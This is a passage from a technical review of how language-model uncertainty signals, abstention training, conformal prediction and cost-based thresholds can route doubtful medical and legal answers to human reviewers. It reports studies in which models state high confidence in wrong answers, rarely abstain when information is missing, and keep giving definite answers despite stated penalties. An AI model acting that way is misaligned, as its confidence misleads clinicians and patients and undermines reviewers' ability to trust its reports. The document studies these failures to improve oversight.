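Some of these activations differ between names the model has learned about and names it hasn't. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, examined this in two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with 12,293 unfinished sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They measured how much each answer depended on the name by blocking the path that carries information from the name to the end of the sentence. They classed a wrong answer as associated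 with the name if blocking the path changed the model's predictions more than it did, on average, for right answers. They classed the other wrong answers as unassociated, meaning that the model had given a plausible answer that depended little on the name.

In Llama's middle layers, the activations for the name were about 5% weaker, measured by vector length, before unassociated errors than before correct answers. They were about as strong before associated errors as before correct answers. Their strength therefore shows whether the model is drawing on something it learned about the name, but not whether what it retrieves is true.

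Associated errors were also harder to detect. For Llama, the methods that Cheang and colleagues tested had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated ones. When trained to withhold answers, the model withheld 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones.

### The same wrong answer every time

In an associated error, a model gives a familiar answer instead of the right one. For example, it completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", where he worked for years, instead of "Honolulu". A model could likewise recommend lamotrigine for the patient with porphyria just because it is a familiar epilepsy drug. It could give that answer a high token probability, state 95% confidence and repeat the recommendation in all ten drafts.

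Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much such repetition weakens each signal. For each question, they took a model's most probable answer and drew 15 more with some randomness. They counted an error as repeated if the first answer was wrong and all the others meant the same thing, and as varying if the wrong answers differed between samples. The table gives the range of AUROC across four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of science and trivia questions.

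| Signal | What it needs | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-check | Probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | Activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe with a second model | Activations of both models | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

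The probes in the table were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, which is closer to how a hospital would use them. Semantic entropy cannot detect repeated errors, because identical answers have an entropy near zero. It can even do worse than guessing, since some correct answers vary slightly between samples and so look less certain than the repeated errors. The drop in performance for token probabilities and probes is more informative, because their definitions don't imply it.

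Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between answers to the same question became much rarer as models grew, but the number of errors that models repeated stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of all errors in the larger models. If this trend continues in frontier models, which the study did not include, checking whether a model repeats its answer will become a less reliable way to detect errors as models improve.

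A second model helps because different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B repeated one. The second model also needs only the text of the question and answer, so a hospital could use an open model to check a closed one. In one test, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone detected the repeated errors of the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B better than a probe on Qwen did (0.87 against 0.83). But these results come from trivia and science questions, and two models that learned about lamotrigine from the same web pages might well make the same mistake about it.

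Tong and colleagues instead look for the misleading association in the question itself. One example question describes a musician on the Warner Bros. Records label who was not associated with an act called All-Stars. The label fits both Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, but only Stewart fits the second clue. A model answers "Clapton", probably because it links him more strongly with the label. The method finds the phrase with the most influence on the answer, here the label, and removes it. If the answer then shifts towards Stewart and the remaining clue has a strong effect, the original answer was probably wrong. When the original answer is right, removing the key phrase usually leaves the model with no clear answer.

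On questions about scientists for which Llama 3.1 8B had the necessary knowledge, this method had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.52 for semantic entropy. The method's AUROC fell to 0.79 when the researchers included questions for which the model lacked the knowledge. It requires access to the model's internals and many extra computations per question, though faster versions did almost as well. Most of the tests also supplied two candidate answers or used a language model to generate the second, which suits a doctor's open question less well.

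### How rarity affects these signals

Few studies test uncertainty signals separately on rare and common questions, and their results differ depending on what the researchers counted as rare. Cheang and colleagues grouped their questions by the subject's Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors, and 94% were unassociated errors, which probes detect well. In the most popular group, associated errors made up 14% of all answers, or about 3 in 10 of the wrong ones.

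*SpanUQ* (2026) also found that internal signals still work on rare subjects. It uses the activations of Qwen3-14B to score individual phrases in a biography. For people with fewer than 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month, the AUROC was 0.937, less than two points below the figure for better-known people. But that group contained only 64 prompts, and everyone in it was well known enough to have a Wikipedia page.

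Confidence is an even less reliable sign of error when the model chooses a popular answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) grouped multiple-choice answers by the popularity of the option chosen. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 in all three groups, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. An accuracy of 3% means that the popular options in this test were nearly always wrong, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary questions. The flat confidence is the more useful result, because it means that the models' confidence did not reflect the higher error rate. When the right choice was "None of the above", the models picked it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

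The tenant's question combines a rare subject with a common answer. A small county's name should produce weak activations, which a probe could detect, but "14 days" is a familiar notice period that the model might give with full confidence. None of these studies tested that combination.

Some evidence suggests that newer models hold back on obscure subjects without being told to. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared what models stated about 600 subjects that had varying numbers of entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-5.4 gave fewer of the expected facts about the least popular subjects than about the most popular (34% against 47%), but its statements about the least popular were more often correct (69% against 62%). DeepSeek V3.2 was less accurate on the least popular subjects (37% against 48%). GPT-5.4's results would fit a model that omits what it is unsure of, but the experiment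 measured knowledge, not uncertainty.

### Exam questions with missing details

Machcha and colleagues tested whether medical models recognise when they lack essential information. They started with multiple-choice questions from a US medical licensing exam and from AMBOSS, a private question bank. They made three more versions of each question. One added an option to abstain, another removed key details with the help of GPT-4.1 mini, and the third did both. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which produces a set of answers large enough to include the right one 90% of the time. A larger set meant more uncertainty.

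Adding the option to abstain generally increased uncertainty much more than removing the details did, and doing both increased it most. For a trigger to work well, missing details should raise uncertainty more than the option to abstain does, since a doctor who loses a key test result should become less certain whether or not the form has a "don't know" box. Part of the effect may be an artefact, because an extra option also increases the maximum size of the set.

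Human annotators reviewed some of the questions that had missing details and an option to abstain, and judged abstaining medically appropriate in 78% of them. When a model abstained, the annotators agreed 71% of the time, but the models abstained in only 13% of the cases where the annotators thought they should. A hospital that relied only on the model's choice to abstain would therefore miss about seven in eight of the cases that needed escalation.

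Training can improve a model's ability to recognise uncertain cases. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, using hospital notes, about half of which lacked enough evidence to meet the criteria for a diagnosis. Four open models with 70 billion parameters recognised at most 6% of the uncertain cases. After further training on notes annotated against the diagnostic criteria, they recognised 59% to 66%, but an average of only 47% for diseases left out of the training. Rare diseases are likely to be left out, because few hospitals have enough annotated cases to train on.

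The untrained models did better on published case reports, where they averaged 40%. Five larger commercial models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, averaged 52%, and the specially trained models reached 80% to 90%. Published reports are usually tidier than hospital notes, so these figures probably overstate how well the models would do on a ward.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that writing out intermediate steps before answering, as reasoning models do, made models worse at noticing missing information, although it might be expected to help. They tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including over 35,000 with no definite answer. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A model could pass by asking for the weight, noting what was missing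 or saying that it didn't know.

The models recognised nearly all the unanswerable questions in a set about things nobody knows, but almost none of those in MediQ, a medical set. Model size made almost no difference. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with versions without reasoning training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, including on the mathematics and science questions that such training targets. They often expressed uncertainty in their intermediate steps but still gave a definite final answer. A system that could read those steps might use them as a signal, though doing so also increased false alarms.

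Instructions that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model abstain when they should, without many more false alarms. The researchers suspect that reasoning training reduces abstention because it rewards definite, correct answers. The automatic judge's labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are not reliable.

Those models date from early 2025 or before. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions and again found that reasoning training weakened abstention relative to answering. The models also wrote long chains of reasoning on questions they should have declined. The paper reports that rewarding more efficient reasoning improves abstention, so the weakness may come from current training methods rather than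 from reasoning itself.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on robot instructions, some of which referred to missing or ambiguous objects. GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions abstained less often as their reasoning effort increased. But declining to fetch a missing cup is quite different from declining to name a notice period, and neither study reran AbstentionBench on the leading models of late 2026.

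All these tests use questions that lack an answer or a necessary detail. The tenant's question has a definite answer in the county code, and a lawyer could find it. A model that learned to ask for a dog's weight would not necessarily recognise that it had never seen the code. Better scores on AbstentionBench would therefore be only weak evidence that a model can detect when a question falls in a sparse region of its training data.

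### Overlap with data-coverage signals

If uncertainty and data coverage catch different errors, a trigger that uses both could escalate more bad answers than either would alone, but direct evidence is scarce. Zhang and colleagues added corpus counts to token probabilities and saw a clear benefit on only one of three question sets. Min and colleagues found that counts helped with very rare names, while internal signals hardly helped. Cheang and colleagues got strong results for unpopular subjects, which seems to conflict with this finding, but they tested whether a signal separated right answers from wrong ones, while Min and colleagues tested whether a search improved the answer.

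Tong and colleagues sort errors into four types by cause, which gives a better idea of where the signals should overlap. They didn't test corpus counts, so the last column of the table is an inference from how coverage signals work.

| Cause of the error | Uncertainty signals | Data-coverage signals |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Often detect it, because answers vary | Detect it if they measure the fact and not just the names |
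| The model learned something false or outdated | Usually miss it | Miss it unless they check dates or sources |
| A common association displaces the right fact | Usually miss it | Miss it if the names are common |
| The model's reasoning is unstable | Often detect it, because answers vary | Miss it if the topic is well documented |

Wrong knowledge accounted for 48% of Llama's errors on trivia questions in their analysis, so the second row may matter a lot. For instance, a model can state a superseded notice period with complete confidence, and the subject can look well covered. The third row has the same weakness. Cheang and colleagues point out that measures of popularity can't identify associated errors, because these occur mostly on popular subjects.

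Comparing the draft with a reliable source can catch both kinds of error. On Tong and colleagues' full set of scientist questions, a program that checked the competing answers against complete profiles of the scientists had an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.53 for semantic entropy. But the profiles contained the facts needed to settle each question. A current county code would provide such facts, but contradictory pages on lamotrigine would not.

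Combining two signals helps less when they miss the same bad answers. Suppose each signal flags 60% of bad answers and 20% of good ones, and the system escalates any answer that either signal flags. If the signals are independent, the system escalates 84% of bad answers and 36% of good ones. If both signals miss the same bad answers, it escalates only 60% of bad answers but could still escalate 36% of good ones.

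## Setting the threshold

The best threshold for a trigger depends on how the burden of a review compares with the harm from a released error, and on how often the reviewer is wrong.

### The cost rule

C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* examined when a classifier should decline to classify an input, an choice engineers call the reject option. The same reasoning gives a rule for escalation. Let p be the chance that the draft answer is wrong, L the loss from releasing a wrong answer, c the cost of a review, and r the chance that the reviewer gets the question wrong.

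Releasing the draft costs pL on average. Escalating costs c + rL, because the service pays for the review and still bears the harm if the reviewer errs. Escalation is cheaper when pL > c + rL. Dividing by L gives the rule:

escalate if p > c/L + r

Suppose a review costs $40 and a released error costs $2,000. With a perfect reviewer, the service should escalate any draft with more than a 2% chance of being wrong, because $40 is 2% of $2,000. With a reviewer who errs 5% of the time, the threshold rises to 7%. A draft with a 4% chance of error then costs $80 on average to release, but $140 to escalate ($40 for the review plus 5% of $2,000 for the reviewer's errors).

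More serious errors lower c/L but don't change r. Even if a wrong anticonvulsant cost $2 million, the threshold with this reviewer would be just above 5%. Escalation can help only if the reviewer is more reliable than the model on the question being asked.

The rule can also help choose between reviewers. Suppose the porphyria draft has a 30% chance of being wrong and an error costs $2,000. Releasing it without review costs $600 on average. A generalist who charges $40 and errs 20% of the time brings the average cost, including the fee, to $440, and a specialist who charges $200 and errs 2% of the time brings it to $240.

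All of this assumes that p is a real probability, but a model's stated confidence often isn't one, especially on rare questions. When Zong and colleagues split PopQA by popularity, GPT-5 mini's confidence in the answers it released differed from its accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points on the most popular third of facts and 25 points on the least popular third. A service that used the model's stated confidence as p would therefore apply a different threshold to rare questions without knowing it.

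### Rewards that imply a threshold

Developers can also build the rule into a model's training or its prompt. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model with a chance q of being right expects q − λ(1 − q) points from answering. This is positive only when

q > λ/(1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 therefore implies a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 5 implies 83%, and a penalty of 10 implies 91%. This is equivalent to the cost rule with a perfect reviewer. Releasing a good answer saves the $40 review, and releasing a bad one costs $1,960 more than the review would have. The penalty is therefore 1,960/40, or 49, which gives a threshold of 49/50, the same 98% as before.

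Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt has little effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, told them the penalty and asked them to maximise their expected score. Even when the penalty was 100 points, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At that penalty, a model that answered every question and got 10% wrong would average about −9 points per question, whereas one that always abstained would score 0. The models tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro and others from 2025, so newer ones may respond better.

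Training with the penalty, a method the researchers call Reinforced Hesitation, worked better. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, on medical multiple-choice questions, using a different penalty for each copy. The table shows the results on new questions from the same collection.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Implied threshold | Answer rate | Right when it answered |
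|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 54% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 21% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 7% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 91% | under 1% | not reported |

Every model that still answered a useful number of questions was right more often than its threshold required. These models did almost as well on MedQA, which has much longer questions and was not used in training. But with a penalty of 5, a clinician would have to answer 93% of the questions. Many of those escalations would be unnecessary, because the copy trained without a penalty got 48% of those questions right. A penalty of 10 cut a larger model's wrong answers in mathematics from 11.4% to 2.8%, and the model abstained on only 34% of the problems.

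Training also fixes the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one mathematics model to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. If a hospital's review costs changed, it would need to retrain the model, whereas it could change a threshold on an external score in minutes.

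I-CALM, a prompt by Zong and colleagues, awards 1 point for a right answer and 0.4 for "I don't know", and deducts 1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability q of being right, giving it is worth q − (1 − q) points on average, which exceeds 0.4 only when q is above 0.7. A model that followed this rule and estimated q accurately would get at most 30% of its released answers wrong. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini got 36% of its released answers wrong overall and 53% wrong on the least popular third of facts.

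The model was evidently not calculating the threshold. In a simpler version of the prompt, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have moved the threshold to 99.4%, but sensitivity stayed at about 48%. When "I don't know" earned 40 points, answering could never earn more, yet the model still released 68% of its right answers.

I-CALM also adds five short principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Without them, GPT-5 mini answered more questions (68% instead of 56%) and got more of those wrong (42% instead of 36%). But ranking its answers by stated confidence worked slightly better than I-CALM at the same answer rate, with a sensitivity of 66% instead of 64% and a specificity of 82% instead of 81%. For Llama 3 8B, I-CALM was clearly better, with a sensitivity of 69% instead of 64% and a specificity of 81% instead of 64%. A prompt can therefore improve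 which answers a model withholds, but the operator has to measure the resulting threshold instead of inferring it from the stated rewards.

### When bad answers are few

When few drafts are bad, most escalations are false alarms, but a trigger's benefits may still outweigh its drawbacks. Suppose a service receives 10,000 questions a month, 2% of the drafts are bad, and the trigger has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

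| | Bad drafts | Good drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 160 | 980 |
| Released | 40 | 8,820 |

Only 14% of the 1,140 escalations involve a bad draft, so reviewers see about six false alarms for each one. The next table compares three policies at $40 per review and $2,000 per error, assuming that reviewers err at the same rate on good and bad drafts.

| Policy | Total cost, perfect reviewer | Total cost, reviewer wrong 5% of the time |
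|---|---|---|
| Release everything | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Escalate what the trigger flags | $125,600 | $239,600 |
| Review everything | $400,000 | $1,400,000 |

The trigger costs the least in both columns. Reviewing everything costs by far the most when the reviewer is fallible, because a reviewer who errs on 5% of 10,000 questions makes 500 errors, while the model makes only 200. A reviewer who sees a good draft would probably err less often, so the cost shown for reviewing everything with a fallible reviewer is an upper estimate.

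The trigger becomes less worthwhile as models improve. If only 0.2% of drafts were bad, the same trigger would catch 16 of them and raise 998 false alarms. The reviews would cost about $40,600 and prevent at most $32,000 of harm, so the service would do better without the trigger unless it could reduce the false alarms.

A system also needs the right base rate to estimate p. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, asked models to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. One method combined Claude Opus 4.8's scores for the separate facts with formulas that assumed about 90% of cases end in a violation, but only half of the cases in the test sample did. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.46, compared with 0.16 when the model gave a probability directly. A hospital could make a similar mistake by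 tuning a trigger on difficult referrals and then using it for routine questions.

### A limit on reviewers' time

The cost rule assumes the service can buy as many reviews as it wants. To see what happens when it can't, suppose the trigger sorts the same 10,000 questions into five groups by their estimated chance of error, and the estimates are accurate.

| Chance of error | Questions | Bad drafts | Running total of reviews | Running total of bad drafts caught |
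|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 300 | 90 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 500 | 110 |
| 7.8% | 640 | 50 | 1,140 | 160 |
| 0.45% | 8,860 | 40 | 10,000 | 200 |

If the reviewer errs 5% of the time, the threshold is 7%, so the service should escalate the top four groups. The 1,140 reviews would take 228 hours at 12 minutes each. If reviewers have only 100 hours, they can handle 500 questions, and the threshold has to rise above 7.8%. Sensitivity then falls from 80% to 55%, and misses rise from 40 to 90.

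The cap has the same effect as raising the price of a review from $40 to between $56 and $100, which would put the cost rule's threshold between 7.8% and 10%. The 50 additional errors cost $100,000, but the service saves $25,600 on reviews and avoids about $64,000 in reviewer errors, for a net loss of $10,400. It would therefore gain by hiring reviewers for the missing 128 hours if they cost less than about $80 an hour above the usual rate.

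If some errors cost more than others, reviewers with limited time should start with the questions where a review saves the most money. This means ranking questions by (p − r)L instead of by p, where p is the model's chance of error, r is the reviewer's, and L is the cost of an error. With a reviewer who errs 5% of the time, reviewing a drug question with an 8% chance of error and $50,000 at stake saves an average of $1,500. Reviewing a question about clinic opening hours with a 50% chance of error and $100 at stake saves an average of $45.

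### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction lets a service set a threshold without trusting the model's probabilities. It uses a calibration set of past questions whose right answers are known. A simple version with 99 past questions and a target of 90% works as follows.

1. For each past question, take the probability that the model gave to the right answer and subtract it from 1. A high value means that the right answer surprised the model.
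2. Sort the 99 values and find the 90th smallest. The general rule is to round (n + 1) × 90% up to a whole number, where n is the number of past questions. Suppose the value is 0.80.
3. For a new question, keep every candidate answer whose value is 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.20.
4. Release the answer if only one candidate remains, and escalate otherwise.

If the model gives gabapentin a probability of 0.45, lamotrigine 0.35 and clonazepam 0.12, the first two remain as candidates and the question goes to a clinician. If it gives a dose of metformin a probability of 0.97, that dose is the only candidate left and the answer goes straight to the doctor.

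The 90% figure comes from counting. If the new question comes from the same source as the past ones, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, the set includes the right answer. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, although the sets will be larger. In Saka's tests on court cases, every system met or exceeded every target for how often the sets should contain the true outcome. One system built on Claude Opus 4.8 reached 91.3% against a target of 90%.

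The argument also assumes that each question has one right answer, which is doubtful for the porphyria question. More importantly, the guarantee covers all the sets together, not the released answers alone. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and the system keeps both answers for 600 questions and releases a single answer for the other 400. Those 600 sets must contain the right answer, so all 100 permitted misses may fall among the 400 released answers, making 25% of them wrong.

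### Controlling errors among released answers

Risk control directly targets the error rate among released answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a common version in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*. The service starts with a very strict threshold and counts how many answers in the calibration set it would release and how many of those are wrong. It then computes an upper bound on the true error rate, which is the highest rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing that few errors or fewer. For example, 4 errors in 200 answers is a rate of 2%, but the upper bound is about 4.5%.

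If the bound is below the target, the service loosens the threshold slightly and repeats the calculation. It stops when a threshold fails and uses the last one that passed. Testing in a fixed order matters because a service that tried hundreds of thresholds and picked the best would probably choose one that had passed by luck.

A confidence threshold works well only if errors become more common as confidence falls. Li and colleagues found that this pattern weakens when a model has many candidates to choose from. They asked models to pick the answer a human had preferred and measured how often accuracy moved the wrong way as confidence changed. A score of 0 means perfect order and 0.5 means random order. For one large Qwen model choosing among summaries, the score rose from 0.14 with 5 candidates to 0.34 with 20.

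The proposed solution uses conformal prediction to make a shortlist, then applies risk control to the choice within it. With 20 candidates, the figure for that model fell to 0.04 or lower at each step. The guarantees multiply, so 90% at each step gives only 81% overall. The combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist misses the right answer less often as confidence rises. The experiments did not cover diagnosis, but a model that must choose among thousands of rare diseases faces the same difficulty on a larger scale.

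### Why rare questions get the weakest guarantee

A guarantee that holds on average may not hold for a particular group. If rare questions make up 5% of the total and the system gets all of them wrong, it will still be right 90% of the time overall if it answers 94.7% of the rest correctly. Saka's court cases come close to this extreme, because 89.8% of them ended in a violation. A system that always answered "violation" would fall only 0.2 points short of a 90% target while getting every case without a violation wrong.

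Checking the rare group separately requires enough cases. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives an upper bound of about 3/n.

| Cases, all answered correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A hospital would need about 300 cases without an error to show that a model's error rate is below 1%, or about 475 cases if the model made one error. A disease that affects one person in a million has only about 60 patients in a country of 60 million, so no hospital there could collect enough cases from that disease alone.

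### A test on rare diseases

*One Score, Two Decisions*, the August 2026 paper that compared diagnostic accuracy across levels of prevalence, also examined how a threshold behaves on the rarest diseases. The researchers gave each model the recorded findings from 2,000 published patient cases. For each case, the model ranked up to five diseases and gave its confidence in each. The researchers asked when a system should endorse its first choice and when it should leave the case to a specialist.

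Eight small open models ranked the right disease first for at most 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases (those affecting fewer than one person in 100,000). Most of the models did so for 33% to 41% of patients with less rare diseases. A few well-known diseases inflate the results for the less rare group, and neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for about a third of its cases.

Such low accuracy limits what any threshold can achieve. Suppose a model gets 46 of 1,000 patients right and the hospital wants it to answer for 100. Even if a perfect confidence score selected all 46 of those patients, 54 of the 100 answers would still be wrong. In general, if a model is right on a share p of all cases and answers a share a of them, then

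accuracy of released answers ≤ p/a

Here p is a chance of being right, unlike in the cost rule, and the limit is 100% when p is larger than a. Because of this limit, none of the eight small models could reach 50% accuracy while answering 10% of ultra-rare cases. Better calibration or conformal prediction can't fix this, because they only choose among answers the model has already given. Showing doctors the top five diseases raises the limit, because an answer then counts as right if the list contains the disease. Even then, four of the eight models couldn't reach 50%.

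DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, was right for 19% of patients with ultra-rare conditions without extra reasoning and 22% with it, so the limit no longer ruled out the target. A threshold can still fail after passing this check. Llama 3.1 8B could in theory have been 100% accurate if it answered only 2% to 3% of cases, but when answers were selected by the model's own confidence, only about 11% were right.

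The choice of score used to select reliable answers can matter as much as the choice of model. Without genetic data, Exomiser, the conventional diagnostic program, was right for 13.3% of patients with ultra-rare diseases. The researchers first tried to find its most reliable 10% of answers by taking the highest scores, but 228 patients tied for the top score and couldn't be ranked. Selecting the cases with the largest gap between the top two scores worked much better, and 29.0% of those answers were right. The uncertainty range was wide, from 18% to 43%, because many patients shared a disease.

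The gap between the top two scores helps because it removes whatever raises all of a patient's scores together. Suppose a patient with 30 recorded findings has top scores of 90 and 88, and a patient with 5 findings has top scores of 20 and 10. The top score alone makes the first patient's diagnosis look safer, but much of the 90 may just reflect the long list of findings. The gap is 2 for the first patient and 10 for the second, so it favours the second patient's diagnosis, which is further ahead of the next most likely one.

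However, the shared part of the scores can show whether the list contains any right answer. The researchers tested this by deleting some of the abstracts from a system that searched for abstracts relevant to scientific claims. The gap was better than the top score at showing whether the first result was right, but it was the worst of three signals at showing whether any relevant abstract remained. For the tenant's question, a legal service would therefore need one score for choosing between sections and another for detecting that the right county's code isn't in the library.

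The paper also proves that it is impossible to tell which signal will work better from scores alone, without known right answers. It constructs two situations with the same scores and overall accuracy, where the gap is the better signal in one and the top score is better in the other. A hospital therefore has to test both signals on cases with known right answers.

The best result came from a simple program that the researchers built to match patients' findings with stored disease profiles. It was right for 25.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases, and for 81% of the tenth with the largest gap. The 81% is probably too high, because a single contributor account had created 98.7% of the patient records and the same person had written many of the disease profiles. Under the strictest correction for this overlap, only 12% of the selected answers were right. On three collections from other sources,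 the program's overall accuracy was 23%, close to the original 25.6%, but accuracy on the individual collections ranged from 0% to 54%. Incomplete records also reduced accuracy on the selected tenth, which fell from 83% to 62% when the researchers removed the most informative 30% of each patient's findings.

Even the optimistic result would be hard to certify. If the model answers 10% of cases, showing that at least 80% of the released answers are right would take about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare conditions, because the measured accuracy is only one point above that target. Showing that at least 70% are right would take only about 50 answered cases.

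Both counts assume that patients are independent, but patients with the same disease tend to be right or wrong together. The 939 ultra-rare patients in the sample shared 207 diagnoses and carried about as much information as 268 to 322 unrelated patients. A further problem is that a hospital will regularly see diseases that its calibration set doesn't contain. When the researchers tested thresholds on such diseases, the error rate exceeded the promised limit in 11% to 44% of trials, depending on the setting, compared with 13% to 23% when the same diseases could appear in both the calibration and test sets.

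### Separate thresholds, pooling and default escalation

The most direct remedy is to calibrate each group separately, so that good results on common questions can't hide bad ones on rare questions. Saka did this for court cases by using one threshold for predicting a violation and another for predicting none. Together with recalibration and the removal of a faulty formula, this raised the share of would-be errors that the system escalated from 72.1% to 96.3%, and the accuracy of the released predictions from 85.9% to 96.8%.

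The published figures imply that tuning also cut the share of cases the system answered from more than one in four to about one in six, and that the tuned system escalated roughly 80% of the cases it would have got right. Saka, the paper's only author, works at JudicialMind, apparently a legal AI company, which has an interest in showing that such systems are safe. Only about 100 of the 1,000 cases ended without a violation, so even if the system made no errors on them, the upper bound on its error rate for such cases would be about 3%.

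Conformal prediction needs at least 9 past cases in a group to meet a 90% target, and 99 to meet a 99% target. With fewer, it has to keep every candidate answer, so it escalates every question in the group. The service must also be able to assign each question to a group without knowing the answer. A hospital can't apply a special threshold for ultra-rare diseases to a patient it hasn't yet diagnosed. The service could instead group questions by features visible in advance, such as the number of recorded findings, the area of law, the jurisdiction or the amount of text on the subject.

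Pooling combines small groups until there are enough cases. Thirty rare diseases with 10 flawless cases each give 300 cases, which would certify an average error rate below 1% if the cases were independent. But the upper bound on the error rate for any one disease is still 26%, so a disease on which the model does badly could go unnoticed. Pooling is safest when the model gets the questions wrong for similar reasons. County notice rules may be suitable, because a model that guesses a familiar number for one small county will probably do the same for the next.

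If no sensible pool is large enough, the service can escalate every question in the group. This requires no estimate of the model's error rate, but it can use up all the available review time. If 5% of the 10,000 monthly questions fell in such a group, the 500 reviews would take all 100 hours in the earlier example and leave none for risky questions on common subjects. The reviews also produce labelled cases, so the service could eventually calibrate a threshold for the group. That might take weeks for tenancy questions across a state, but decades for a single ultra-rare disease.

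Default escalation can also do harm if the screen simply shows no answer. *One Score, Two Decisions* cites a 2025 study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a system withheld its prediction than when they had no system, because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A hospital should therefore tell the doctor that the system has not assessed the case.

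### Unequal effects on different groups

A threshold can raise average accuracy while leaving the worst-served group further behind, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues described in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). Suppose a model is right on 90% of 900 common questions and 60% of 100 rare ones, which averages 87%. A threshold releases 800 of the common answers, of which 95% are right. It also releases 50 of the rare ones, but the model is just as confident when it is wrong about these, so 60% are still right. Average accuracy among released answers rises to 93%, and the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 35.

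The gap doesn't always grow. In Zong and colleagues' experiment, adding the reward for abstaining and the five principles cut the error rate of GPT-5 mini's released answers by about 11 points on common facts and 12 points on rare ones. The model achieved this by withholding many more answers on rare facts, including right ones. People asking about rare facts therefore got fewer but more reliable answers, which is acceptable only if someone else answers the remaining questions.

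*One Score, Two Decisions* found a larger difference in who receives an answer. The program's gap score tends to grow with the number of recorded findings, so none of the 217 patients with only one or two findings qualified for an endorsed diagnosis, compared with about 25% of patients with more than fifteen. Yet the program was not much worse at diagnosing patients with few findings, ranking the right disease first for 19% of them, against 24% of patients with eight to eleven findings. Patients at their first appointment, or in hospitals that don't record findings in detail, would therefore nearly always have to wait for a specialist. Correcting the score for the number and type of findings lowered accuracy among the selected patients with ultra-rare diseases from 81% to 71%.

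## False alarms and misses in medicine

The $40 review cost in the earlier examples covers only a clinician's time. When a trigger escalates a good answer in a clinic, the patient also has to wait, and may worry or have an unnecessary test. The wait alone can be a burden. MS NOW's *Letting AI process refills is the wrong solution to a pressing problem*, an article by an emergency physician, describes a woman in her sixties who had run out of blood-pressure pills. She couldn't see her doctor for weeks or get anyone to approve the prescription by phone, so she waited four hours in an emergency room for a drug she had taken successfully for five years. A trigger that sent her renewal to a doctor with no free time could have had the same result.

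### Alerts that staff learn to dismiss

Hospitals had decades of experience with automatic warnings before language models arrived. Prescribing software typically uses fixed rules to warn about allergies, high doses and drugs that interact. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts.

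Clinicians are often right to override medication alerts. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts, and that roughly half of the overrides they examined were appropriate. Many of the alerts were therefore false alarms, but clinicians also dismissed many they should have acted on.

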